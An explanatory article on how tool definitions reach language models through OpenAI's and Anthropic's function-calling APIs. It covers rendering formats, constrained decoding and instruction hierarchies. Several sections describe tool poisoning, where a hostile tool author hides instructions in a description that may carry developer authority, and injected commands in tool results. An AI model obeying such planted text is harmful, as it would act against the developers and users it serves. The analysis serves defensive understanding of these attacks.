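# How tool definitions reach a language model: function-calling interfaces and where they place trust

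## What happens between a tool definition and a tool call

Function calling, or tool use, connects a large language model to other software. The model itself only produces text, but some of that text can be a structured request, such as one for the current temperature in Paris. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the answer. Chatbots that search the web and coding assistants that edit files both work this way.

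The developer of an application reaches the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs. Each request contains the user's question and a list of tool definitions. A tool definition has a name, a free-text description of what the tool does, and a schema that lists the parameters the tool accepts. The model provider converts the definition into text and places it in the model's input, so whoever writes a tool description, often someone other than the developer, is writing part of the prompt.

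### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program the model has called. Software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens before the model reads it, a step usually called rendering.

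Rendering uses special tokens to keep messages apart. These are reserved entries in the vocabulary that mark structure, such as where a message starts, which role it has and where it ends. Ordinary text should not be able to produce them. If a user types the exact characters that represent a special token, a well-built API encodes them as plain characters, so the user cannot forge a developer message that way. This protection does not distinguish between pieces of text within a message, where a sentence the developer wrote looks the same as one pasted in from elsewhere. A role also does not prove where a message came from, since OpenAI notes that developers may send assistant messages that no model generated.

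### A definition written out

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both use a weather tool as the standard example in their documentation. The version below follows the format that OpenAI's API accepts and has a required location and an optional unit.

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a town or city right now.",
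  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Place name followed by its country, such as Paris, France"
      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Unit for the temperature"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

Everything under `parameters` follows JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields, types and allowed values of structured data. Here `type` sets the kind of value, `enum` lists the allowed values, and `required` names the fields that must be present. A program can check data against all three. Validators skip the `description` lines because JSON Schema treats them as comments for human readers, but they may be the most informative lines in the definition for a language model. OpenAI's function-calling guide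 tells developers to use the description to explain when and how to use the function, and suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. The weather tool has three descriptions, one for the tool and one for each parameter, and JSON Schema doesn't limit what they contain.

### One exchange, from request to answer

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. The application sends a first request with the question and the tool definition, and the provider renders both. According to OpenAI's guide, the company injects the functions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a special system prompt that the API adds when a request includes tools.

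The model can now answer directly or call the tool, unless the application forces or forbids a call. Anthropic says that Claude calls a tool when the request matches the capability in the tool's description and the context does not already contain the answer. In this case the model generates a tool call with the name `get_current_weather` and the arguments `{"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}`. The API parses that output and returns it to the application as a data object with an identifier.

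So far nothing has happened outside the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the name and the arguments and runs its own function, which might query a weather service over the network. It can also check the arguments first, ask the user for permission, or decline to run the function. For a few tools, such as web search, the provider runs the code itself, and the application usually receives only the result.

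If the function returns 25 degrees Celsius, the application makes a second request containing the definition again, the original question, the model's call and the tool result, which is tagged with that call's identifier. OpenAI's format has a separate tool role for results, while Anthropic's puts them in a labelled block inside a user message. The model then generates either the final answer from this longer sequence, that it is 25 degrees in Paris, or another tool call, in which case the process repeats.

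The definition is therefore in the context when the model chooses a tool, fills in the arguments, interprets the result and writes the answer. It is also there in conversations where the model never calls the tool, so the description can influence the model even then.

Tool definitions also take up room in every request. OpenAI counts callable definitions against the model's context limit, the maximum length of its input, and bills them as input tokens. It suggests, among other things, that developers who run short of space shorten the descriptions. Anthropic also charges for tool names, descriptions and schemas. These charges are decent evidence that all this text reaches the model.

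### The code stays outside

Anthropic states that Claude receives a tool's schema and result but never its implementation. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a tool into executable code on the application's side and a description in the model's context. It observes that the model depends entirely on the description when it selects a tool.

Two versions of `get_current_weather` could share a definition but run different code. One queries a weather service, while the other returns 25 degrees for every city and forwards the user's location to an advertiser. The first request renders to identical tokens in both cases, so the model has no basis for preferring one. After a few calls the results might look suspicious (25 degrees in Antarctica), but the forwarding would leave no trace in the context. Ye and colleagues call tool descriptions a trust boundary for this reason,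 and point out that current tool design assumes descriptions are benign and faithful to the code.

A handful of tools are a partial exception. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, and reports training Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. From this training, the model learns how a tool with a given schema usually behaves, including a good deal that the definition leaves out. But the application supplies the code behind the tool, and the model has no access to that code either.

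### What constrained decoding guarantees

A model that writes its arguments without constraints can get their form wrong, for example by leaving out a required field or inventing a unit. In OpenAI's 2024 tests on complex schemas, gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while a newer model trained for the task reached 93%. Constrained decoding removes the remaining errors by preventing the model from generating any token that would break the schema.

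OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure. Software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output and can cope with structures nested inside one another to any depth. After each token that the model generates, the software works out which tokens the grammar permits next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and V is the set of permitted tokens, sampling then uses

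p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), summing over all v in V, if t is in V, and p′(t) = 0 if it is not.

For the weather tool, the first token must open a JSON object. Once the model has written `"unit": "`, it can only continue with tokens that lead to `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. It cannot write `kelvin`, even if it assigns `kelvin` a high probability. With this constraint, the newer model's score rose from 93% to 100%.

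OpenAI's setting for this is strict mode, which requires some changes to the definition. The schema must forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, so it can't directly express an optional unit. The workaround in OpenAI's guide is to keep `unit` required but allow its value to be null. Strictly, JSON Schema then requires null in the `enum` list as well, although the guide's own example omits it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that the developer need not worry about a missing required key or an invalid enum value. The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens before it finishes.

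The formula also shows that the guarantee doesn't cover which valid value the model chooses, because the constraint leaves the ratios between the permitted tokens' probabilities unchanged. According to Anthropic, if a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while a Claude Sonnet model might fill in New York and Fahrenheit. That guess satisfies the schema, and strict mode could even make the problem slightly worse, because once a call has begun, the grammar requires a location but allows any string.

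Constrained decoding applies only to what the model writes, not to what it reads. A tool description can be false, out of date or hostile while every call that results from it is well formed. The dishonest weather tool above would pass every check in strict mode.

### Which instructions count

Since all messages end up in one sequence, a model needs a way to choose between conflicting instructions. Providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message roles by authority. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec puts its own fixed "root" rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines that context can override. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. If the developer of a weather app asks for Celsius only and the user asks for Fahrenheit, the model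 should follow the developer. If the weather service returns a temperature followed by an instruction to open a web page, the model should ignore that instruction unless a higher-ranking one has delegated authority to the tool's output.

That edition is no longer current. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new one that reorganises the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

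Models learn the hierarchy in training, which makes them less likely to obey a stray order in a tool result. This is a much weaker barrier than constrained decoding, which makes it impossible for the model to output `kelvin`. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because models can generalise from their training in unintended ways.

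Tool definitions fit awkwardly into this order. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a system or developer message lists the available tools with some documentation for each, and all unquoted plain text in such a message is treated as possible instructions with that message's authority. Together, these rules appear to give a sentence in a tool description the rank of the developer, or even of OpenAI, while a sentence in the same tool's result has no rank at all. It is also unclear what should happen if a description contradicts the developer's own instructions. The Model Spec favours the later message when instructions of equal rank conflict, which does not help when both are in the same message.

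### Who can write or alter the text

As many as five parties may have influenced the description of `get_current_weather` by the time it reaches a model. The tool author writes the function and normally its description. The application developer decides which tools to offer and writes the instructions around them. In the simplest case, one person fills both roles and trust is hardly an issue.

A definition may go through a framework, a library that manages the request-to-result loop and often generates definitions from program code. Official libraries do some of this too. OpenAI's can build a schema from type declarations in Python or JavaScript, though they do not support every feature of those declarations. The definition may also go through a host, an application that collects definitions from separate servers and passes them to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard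 for such connections, has made this common, and the people who write the servers can be strangers to everyone else involved. The model provider comes last. It renders the definition and may also edit it. For example, if a developer leaves the strict setting out of a request to OpenAI's Responses API, the API tries to rewrite the schema into a form that strict mode accepts.

Any of these parties can introduce an error, and a hostile tool author can deliberately misdirect the model by putting instructions to it inside a tool definition. This attack, called tool poisoning, needs no access to the developer's systems beyond a tool that somebody chose to install.

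Suppose the company that runs the weather service also wrote the tool's definition. If it appends an instruction to the temperature it returns, the instruction arrives as a tool result, which the model should not obey. If it puts the same words in the tool's description, they arrive inside a system or developer message. The company is no more trustworthy in the second case, and nobody may have decided to trust it more. Its text could acquire the developer's authority when the developer installs the tool, when a host or framework copies the definition into a request, when the provider renders it, or only when the model acts on it.

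## OpenAI: definitions rendered as TypeScript-like text

OpenAI's function-calling guide says that functions are inserted into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, but it does not show that syntax. For its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, OpenAI has published both the format and the program that produces it. A reader can therefore trace the weather tool from its definition to the text that a gpt-oss model receives. It is less certain how well this account fits OpenAI's closed models.

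### A reconstruction from 2023

OpenAI launched function calling in June 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was one of the first models to support it. Developers sent their function definitions as JSON, as they do now, and OpenAI did not publish the text it converted them into.

Outside developers soon had a plausible account of how OpenAI presents tool definitions to its models. Guidance is an open-source library for controlling the output of language models, and its developers wanted users to see the same text as the model. Guidance's *Getting language models to use external tools (a.k.a. function calls)* shows a complete system message for the mock weather function from OpenAI's documentation. The message opens with "You are a helpful assistant", followed by a heading for tools, a group called `functions`, and the weather function written as a type in the style of TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript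 in which programmers declare what kind of value each variable holds.

The tutorial describes its method as "we just asked ChatGPT what it expects". That is weak evidence, since a model can invent a description of its own prompt. The tutorial's working example doesn't strengthen the evidence, because Guidance converted the TypeScript back into an ordinary API request before sending it. The run would have succeeded whatever syntax OpenAI used.

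Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI released the gpt-oss models and their format, Harmony. Harmony's tool section matches Guidance's version almost line for line, including the underscore that stands for the function's argument. ChatGPT probably reproduced a syntax from its training, and OpenAI probably kept that syntax for two years.

### The weather tool in Harmony

OpenAI (2025) trained the gpt-oss models on Harmony and warns that they will not work correctly without it. Developers who use gpt-oss through a hosting provider never handle the format, because the provider's software does the rendering. Those who run the models themselves can use OpenAI's renderer or write their own. From the definition of `get_current_weather`, OpenAI's renderer produces this:

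```
# Tools

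## functions

namespace functions {

// Look up the weather in a town or city right now.
type get_current_weather = (_: {
// Place name followed by its country, such as Paris, France
location: string,
// Unit for the temperature
unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

The renderer starts with a namespace, a named group of tools. OpenAI recommends naming it `functions` to avoid clashes with other tools the model may have been trained on. Inside the namespace, the renderer writes the tool as a type, with its name first, then its parameters in braces, then `=> any`, which leaves the kind of result open. OpenAI tells developers to always write `any` there, and the API's function definitions have no field for the result.

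Each parameter takes up one line. `location` has no mark because the schema lists it as required, while the question mark after `unit` makes that parameter optional. The `enum` list becomes a union, TypeScript's notation for a choice between values, with a vertical bar between them. All three descriptions become comments, each on the line above what it describes. If the schema also gave the unit a default of Celsius, the renderer would add `// default: celsius` at the end of the `unit` line. The default would reach the model only as a comment, so the tool's own code would have to apply it.

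The model reads the comments and types in this text together, and when a tool has an uninformative name, the comments may be the only indication of what it does. A TypeScript compiler would skip the comments, much as a JSON Schema validator skips descriptions, but no compiler processes this text.

### What the renderer drops

The file *encoding.rs* in the source code of OpenAI's renderer converts tool definitions into TypeScript-like text. In version 0.0.3, it handles only part of JSON Schema and silently ignores the rest.

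Suppose a forecast tool takes an integer called `days`, between 1 and 7. The renderer turns integers into numbers and ignores `minimum` and `maximum`, so the model receives `days: number`, which doesn't show that the value must be a whole number from 1 to 7. The renderer also ignores `pattern`, which sets a string's format, and `additionalProperties`, which can forbid extra fields. It renders a field as `any` if the field is defined only through `anyOf` (a choice between several schemas) or `$ref` (a pointer to a schema elsewhere). Such fields are common because Pydantic, a Python library whose types OpenAI's helpers can convert, uses `anyOf` for optional values.

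The renderer garbles some constructions. For a list in which every item is one of the two units, it writes `"celsius" | "fahrenheit"[]`, which in TypeScript means either the single word "celsius" or a list containing only "fahrenheit". A capable model will probably guess what the developer meant. It has less information when a field may be either a string or null, because the renderer then writes `string | null` and omits the `enum` that lists the two permitted units.

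These are properties of an early version. OpenAI (2025) had released version 0.0.8 by November 2025 and may have closed some of the gaps. Where gaps remain, a model can break a rule it never received, and to the developer it will look as if the model ignored the rule.

Developers can compensate by stating the schema's limits as free text in the description, which the renderer copies in full. The renderer also copies free text from titles, examples, default values and `enum` entries, so someone who vets a stranger's tool by reading only its descriptions would miss some of the text that reaches the model.

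### Strict mode

Developers lose the `enum` when they follow OpenAI's own workaround for optional fields in strict mode, which is to keep `unit` required and declare its type as `["string", "null"]`.

If OpenAI renders that schema for its closed models the way version 0.0.3 does for gpt-oss, the model has to fill in `unit` without the permitted values in its prompt. Constrained decoding would still restrict it to those values, so the call would look fine. A self-hosted gpt-oss model lacks that protection unless the operator adds it. OpenAI says that output format schemas, which go into the same message as the functions, influence the model but don't guarantee that its output will match, so the operator has to build a grammar and enforce it during sampling.

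For customers of OpenAI's own service, the default for the `strict` setting depends on whether they use the older Chat Completions API or the newer Responses API. A smaller difference is that Chat Completions expects the name, description and parameters inside a nested `function` object.

| `strict` | Responses | Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|
| true | Enforces the schema, or rejects the request if the schema breaks the rules | Same |
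| left out | Converts the schema if possible, otherwise makes a best effort | Makes a best effort |
| false | Makes a best effort | Makes a best effort |

The weather tool breaks the rules of strict mode because it doesn't forbid extra fields and leaves `unit` off the required list. With `strict` set to true, either API would reject it and list the missing constraints. With `strict` left out, Responses would try to adapt the schema, while Chat Completions would accept it unchanged, and the model could then answer with `kelvin`. A developer who moves an application between the two APIs can therefore gain or lose a guarantee without editing the tool definition. If Responses cannot adapt a schema, it returns `strict: false` in its reply, which is easy to overlook.

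GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, accepts tools only through the Responses API, and OpenAI's examples for Chat Completions use GPT-5.6 instead. If a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further on their own data) calls several functions in one turn, OpenAI currently turns off strict mode for those calls.

### Custom tools

Function tools take their arguments as JSON. OpenAI also offers custom tools, which take a plain string. They suit input that is awkward to wrap in JSON, such as program code. The default format is unconstrained text, according to OpenAI's API reference. A custom tool with this default has a name and a description but no schema, so the description has to explain what the input should contain.

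The developer can add a grammar, written as a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or in a variation of Lark, a notation for context-free grammars. The API then applies constrained decoding, as in strict mode. For instance, a custom weather tool could accept only a place name followed by C or F.

A tool's grammar can contradict its description, as it does in one of OpenAI's examples. In the Python and JavaScript versions, the description of a tool called `timestamp` specifies a 24-hour format, but the regular expression accepts only hours from 1 to 12 followed by AM or PM. A model following the description would try to write 22:00, but the grammar would force it to write 10PM. The Go, Java and Ruby versions don't mention 24 hours.

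OpenAI also warns that a badly chosen grammar can push a model towards output unlike anything it learned in training. This output may be very long, repetitive or senseless and still satisfy the grammar. OpenAI suggests, among other remedies, explaining the grammar in the tool description, so developers may need to describe in words a constraint that the software already enforces.

### From the call to the result

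Harmony uses seven special tokens, and each has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. The renderer ends the prompt with the token that starts a message and the word `assistant`, and the model continues from there. It normally writes some reasoning first, in a message with the label `analysis`. Such labels, which Harmony calls channels, separate text for the user from internal text. If the model then decides to look up the weather in Paris, it writes a second message made up of these pieces:

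| Piece | How Harmony encodes it |
|---|---|
| Start of the message | Special token 200006 |
| `assistant` | Ordinary text |
| Channel marker | Special token 200005 |
| `commentary to=functions.get_current_weather` | Ordinary text |
| Data-type marker | Special token 200003 |
| `json` | Ordinary text |
| End of the header, start of the content | Special token 200008 |
| `{"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}` | Ordinary text |
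| Tool-call marker | Special token 200012 |

The last token is the signal for the software to stop generating and run the function. The data-type marker only labels the arguments as JSON and doesn't check them against the schema.

The result comes back as a new message. Its header starts with `functions.get_current_weather` where other messages have their role, so the tool's name, rather than the word "tool", identifies the message as a tool result. The message is addressed to the assistant, uses the `commentary` channel and contains the output, such as `{"temperature": 25}`. The renderer then appends another message start and the word `assistant`, and the model reads the whole sequence again before it answers on the `final` channel.

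That sequence includes the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it between a tool call and its result. Its API has a similar rule for reasoning models. So if a tool description has steered the model's reasoning, that reasoning is still in the context with the description when the result arrives.

Version 0.0.3 of the renderer does not always reproduce this sequence exactly. When it replays an earlier call, it encodes the data-type marker as ordinary characters instead of the special token. Even OpenAI's own software can therefore show a model a slightly different history from the one the model produced. How much this affects the model is unclear.

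### One message, two authors

In Harmony, the developer message contains the developer's instructions under the heading `# Instructions`, followed by the tools under `# Tools`. According to OpenAI's source code, the renderer joins the two parts with a blank line and encodes them together as ordinary text.

A tool author therefore cannot use a description to forge the end of the message, but only a heading separates the tool author's text from the developer's.

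The comment marks help a little. The renderer puts one in front of every line of a tool's main description, but in a parameter's description, version 0.0.3 marks only the first line. A second line starts at the left margin and looks the same as the developer's own text.

The same file defines a pair of tokens to mark the beginning and end of untrusted text. None of the file's rendering functions use them, and OpenAI's guide to Harmony omits them from its list of special tokens. OpenAI has evidently considered marking untrusted text, but nothing in the code indicates that OpenAI would have counted tool descriptions as untrusted, or that it trained any model to respect the markers.

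### System message or developer message

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use two built-in tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter. Their definitions go in the system message, and the developer's functions go in the developer message. When instructions conflict, the models are supposed to rank them by role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. In Harmony, the description of `get_current_weather` therefore ranks above the user's messages, while the temperature that the tool returns ranks last.

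If the developer has defined any functions, the renderer adds only one line about them to the system message. This line directs all function calls to the `commentary` channel. The definitions stay in the developer message.

That appears to conflict with the API guide, which says OpenAI injects functions into the system message. If both statements were literally true of the same model, a third party's tool description would outrank the instructions of the developer who installed the tool. It seems more likely that the guide uses "system message" loosely, since OpenAI notes that Harmony's developer message is what people usually mean by "system prompt". In Guidance's example from 2023, the instructions and the tools also shared one system message, so the guide's wording may be older than the distinction between system and developer messages.

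Developers using OpenAI's closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, send tool definitions to the API as JSON and get JSON back, but they cannot inspect the tokens in between. The public documentation does not specify whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses Harmony or a successor, which message holds the functions, which parts of a schema the conversion drops, or whether anything marks off third-party text.

OpenAI's closed models of 2025 likely read something close to the text above, which matches the 2023 reconstruction. OpenAI also designed Harmony to resemble the Responses API. Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI's guide for people who run the models, writes that gpt-oss behaves more like some of the company's other models than like existing open ones, and gives Harmony as an example. The inference is weaker for the models of late 2026, because the company has had more than a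 year to change the format.

### Where the Model Spec ranks a definition

The order of roles only matters if a model treats tool descriptions as a source of instructions, and OpenAI's own tools require it to. In Harmony, the built-in browser's description prescribes a citation format for the model's answers and forbids direct quotations of more than ten words from the tool's output. A model would break these rules if it treated the description only as information. But following them gives it some reason to follow a third party's description too, even if that description contains quite different instructions.

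OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not clearly state how much authority a tool description has. Its rules seem to give the description the same rank as the message that contains it, so a tool author's text in Harmony would carry the developer's authority.

The Model Spec's tie-breaking rules could make this worse. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, notes that among instructions of equal rank, explicit ones override implicit ones before the preference for later ones applies. If a weather app's developer writes instructions for a French audience without mentioning units, and the tool's description asks for all temperatures in Fahrenheit, the description takes precedence because only it is explicit. If both are explicit and the model considers position within a message, the description may still take precedence, because Harmony places tools after instructions.

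The current edition, from October 2026, keeps the same order of authority. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec also remains the only source of root-level instructions, so no tool definition could have that authority, even in a system message.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a section added in the new edition on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), such material should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. That makes it evidence about the user's wishes rather than an instruction. If a calendar tool returns a trip to Oslo, for example, the model may infer which city's weather the user wants, but it should not follow a command hidden in the calendar entry.

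Two further changes affect tools written by strangers. Mowshowitz finds that the listed sources of risk now include manipulation by third parties, which would cover a hostile tool author. The previous list had only misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The second change could weaken protection against such an author. OpenAI has moved the rule about controlling and communicating the side effects of actions from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A developer outranks the user and can presumably override it too. If a tool description counts as the developer's words, then on a literal reading it could also override the rule. OpenAI surely doesn't intend that, and a model trained to recognise third-party manipulation might well refuse to follow such a description.

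OpenAI has also measured its models' compliance with the Model Spec as a whole, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reports that newer models respect the order of authority better than older ones. But the overall figures also cover matters such as tone and personality, and they predate GPT-6. They include no separate score for conflicting instructions in tool definitions.

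## Anthropic: a system prompt built from the tools parameter

Anthropic publishes part of the text that Claude receives, while OpenAI does not publish the text that its closed models receive. A developer sends the tools, the system prompt and the conversation in separate fields of a request, and Anthropic's API combines the tools and the system prompt into one system prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for the combined prompt, with placeholders for the parts that vary or that Anthropic leaves out.

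### The template

The assembled prompt for the weather tool looks roughly like this. The lines in parentheses summarise text or stand for parts that Anthropic does not show.

```
(opening sentence: Claude has tools for answering the question)
(formatting instructions, unpublished)
(rules for writing parameter values)
Here are the functions available in JSONSchema format:
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
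  "description": "Look up the weather in a town or city right now.",
  "input_schema": {
    (location and unit, defined as before)
  }
}
(the developer's own system prompt)
(tool configuration, unpublished)
```

The definition is almost the same as OpenAI's, except that Anthropic calls the schema `input_schema`. The exact layout of the JSON is a guess, but the heading above it indicates that Claude reads JSON Schema rather than a TypeScript-like translation. If the API copies the schema unchanged, Claude also receives limits such as `minimum` and `pattern`, which OpenAI's gpt-oss renderer drops.

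The weather tool's text comes before the developer's own text in the system prompt. The rules for prompt caching support this. Anthropic can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it in later requests, but only up to the first point where the text differs. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* and *Prompt caching*, the second of which covers the newest models, both give the order as tools, then system prompt, then messages, so editing one tool description invalidates the whole cache.

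OpenAI's Harmony format has the opposite order. If Claude followed OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions wins, Anthropic's order would favour the developer over the tool author, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to follow it. The order does let developers comment on definitions Claude has already read, for example to explain that an outside company supplied the weather tool.

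### Tagged text instead of JSON

When Claude calls a tool, the rules require it to write strings and numbers as they are, and lists and objects as JSON. Anthropic adds that spaces in strings are preserved, and that its software parses the output with regular expressions and does not require valid XML.

XML puts each value between a named opening tag and a closing tag. In valid XML, a writer has to replace certain characters inside a value with codes, so the ampersand in "Trinidad & Tobago" becomes `&amp;`. Software that uses regular expressions can instead take every character between the tags around the `location` value, so Claude can write the ampersand as it is.

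This matters more for tools that write program code, which is full of angle brackets, quotation marks and line breaks. Valid XML requires escaping the brackets, and JSON requires escaping the quotation marks and line breaks. With tags and regular expressions, Claude can write the code exactly as it should appear in the file. One possible weakness is a value that contains its own closing tag, and Anthropic does not explain how the parser handles it.

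Developers never handle the tags, because the API converts the call into a JSON object before returning it. Leaked text from Anthropic's chat apps gives some idea of what Claude reads and writes. In the passages Willison (2025) reproduces in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, both the calls and their results are in tagged blocks.

### The 2024 format

Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes a format from before the `tools` parameter, in which developers wrote such tags by hand to define every tool in the prompt. The definition of a weather tool contained a name, an explanation and a list of parameters, all in XML tags. It also described what the function returned and which errors it could raise. The current format has no separate fields for these.

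The developer's software also had to tell the API to stop generating when Claude closed its block of function calls, extract the function's name and arguments, run the function, and add the result to the prompt in another tagged block. Anthropic recommended no more than three to five tools.

The example prompt for the legacy format opens with the same sentence as today's template. Anthropic seems to have taken a prompt that developers once pasted in themselves and built it into the API. Anthropic says the newer structure is more reliable, but developers can no longer choose where a definition goes, because the `tools` parameter fixes its position. In 2024, a developer could have put a third party's tool description after their own instructions, with a warning beside it.

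Anthropic has also changed its advice on descriptions. In 2024, it asked for clear, concise text with enough detail to show when to use the function. It now asks for "extremely detailed descriptions" of at least three or four sentences and calls them by far the most important factor in tool performance. By that standard, the weather tool's one-sentence description is too short. It should also cover when not to use the tool and what the tool does not return, such as a forecast.

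Anthropic's documentation gave the same template in October 2025 and November 2026. The November 2026 page uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples and includes Claude Fable 5.2 in its list of restrictions.

### What the extra text costs

The template applies to every model, but the unpublished parts evidently differ. Anthropic lists how many tokens the tool-use prompt adds to a request, not counting the definitions, and the number depends on the model and the `tool_choice` setting. With `auto`, the default, Claude can call a tool or answer directly. With `any` it must call one of the tools, with `tool` it must call a particular one, and with `none` it cannot call any.

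| Model | `auto` or `none` | `any` or `tool` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 286 | Not supported |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 286 | Not supported |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 286 | 406 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 313 | 315 |

The highest figures in Anthropic's list are 675 tokens for `auto` and 804 for a forced call. The template's published sentences total about 70 words, so probably more than half of the added text is unpublished, even when it is only 286 tokens long.

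Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so 286 tokens cost about a tenth of a cent. A long tool description can easily cost more.

Haiku 5.5 uses 120 more tokens when the developer forces a tool call. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that changing `tool_choice` leaves the cached definitions and system prompt intact. The extra text therefore probably comes after both, where the template has "tool configuration".

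The overhead for `none` is the same as for `auto` as long as the request includes a tool. This suggests that the definitions stay in the prompt even when Claude is not allowed to call the tools. A developer who wants to keep a suspicious description away from Claude should remove the tool from the request, since forbidding calls is probably not enough.

### Forced calls

To force a tool call, the API writes the beginning of Claude's reply itself, which is called prefilling. The reply starts as a tool call, and Claude can only complete it. Claude cannot explain the call first, even if the user asks it to, and it cannot ask for missing information. If the user has not named a city, for example, Claude has to invent one.

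Prefilling also leaves no room for thinking, the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic deals with this differently from model to model:

- If the developer has switched on manual extended thinking, an older setting, the API returns an error.
- Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which think by default, accept a forced call but skip thinking for that response.
- Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject forced calls whatever the thinking settings, as do Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

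Developers cannot get around this on Fable 5.2 by writing the prefill themselves, because the model also rejects developer-written prefills. They can still forbid tool calls but can no longer require one.

In July 2026, Anthropic recommended combining `any` with strict mode to guarantee both a tool call and valid arguments. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, it now recommends `auto` with strict mode, which guarantees that any call has valid arguments but not that Claude will make one. Developers can ask for a call in the prompt, but the tool descriptions also affect whether Claude makes it. The descriptions therefore have more influence on the newest models than they had when developers could force a call.

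### Examples and strict mode

A definition can include `input_examples`, a list of sample arguments that the API adds to the prompt alongside the schema. For the weather tool, one example might be `{"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}` and another `{"location": "Oslo, Norway"}`. The second shows that the unit is optional, which is otherwise clear only from the `required` list. A simple example adds about 20 to 50 tokens and a complex one 100 to 200.

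The API checks every example against the schema and rejects the request if one fails. This check is weak for the weather tool because `location` accepts any string, including a paragraph of instructions. A tool's name is harder to misuse because it can contain only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, although Anthropic recently raised its maximum length from 64 characters to 128.

Anthropic's strict mode uses constrained decoding, as OpenAI's does. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting also guarantees that any tool Claude calls exists.

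The weather tool needs less rewriting for Anthropic's strict mode than for OpenAI's. Anthropic's weather example adds a line that forbids extra fields but leaves `unit` optional, so developers can avoid the null-value workaround that caused the gpt-oss renderer to lose the list of permitted units.

In strict mode, the API puts a schema in the prompt and also compiles it into a grammar, which Anthropic caches for up to 24 hours after its last use. The cached schemas lack the protections that Anthropic gives health information in messages, so Anthropic tells developers to keep patient data out of field names and `enum` lists.

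### Operators, users and tool results

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the developers who build on its platform) and users. Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. If the two disagree, Claude should usually follow the operator, but no operator may direct Claude to work against users' basic interests, for instance by collecting their data without authorisation.

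Tool results don't come from a principal. Anthropic groups them with documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and wants Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them without obeying them. OpenAI's rule that tool messages have no authority has much the same effect. Anthropic relies on Claude to judge whether a result is accurate. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and be more sceptical of an unreliable website.

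Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to put third-party content only in tool results, never in a system prompt or the plain text of a user message, because Anthropic has trained Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. It also advises developers to keep their own instructions out of tool results, where Claude might ignore them or report them as an attack.

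### A definition from a third party

Anthropic says third-party content should not go in the system prompt. An operator who installs another company's weather tool cannot follow this advice for the tool's description, because the API puts the description there.

Anthropic lists web pages, emails, documents and tool results as examples of third-party content, but not tool definitions. It recommends using a tool's description to explain where the tool's results come from, so that Claude can judge how far to trust them. That works well if the developer wrote the description, but if the weather company wrote it, the company can vouch for its own results.

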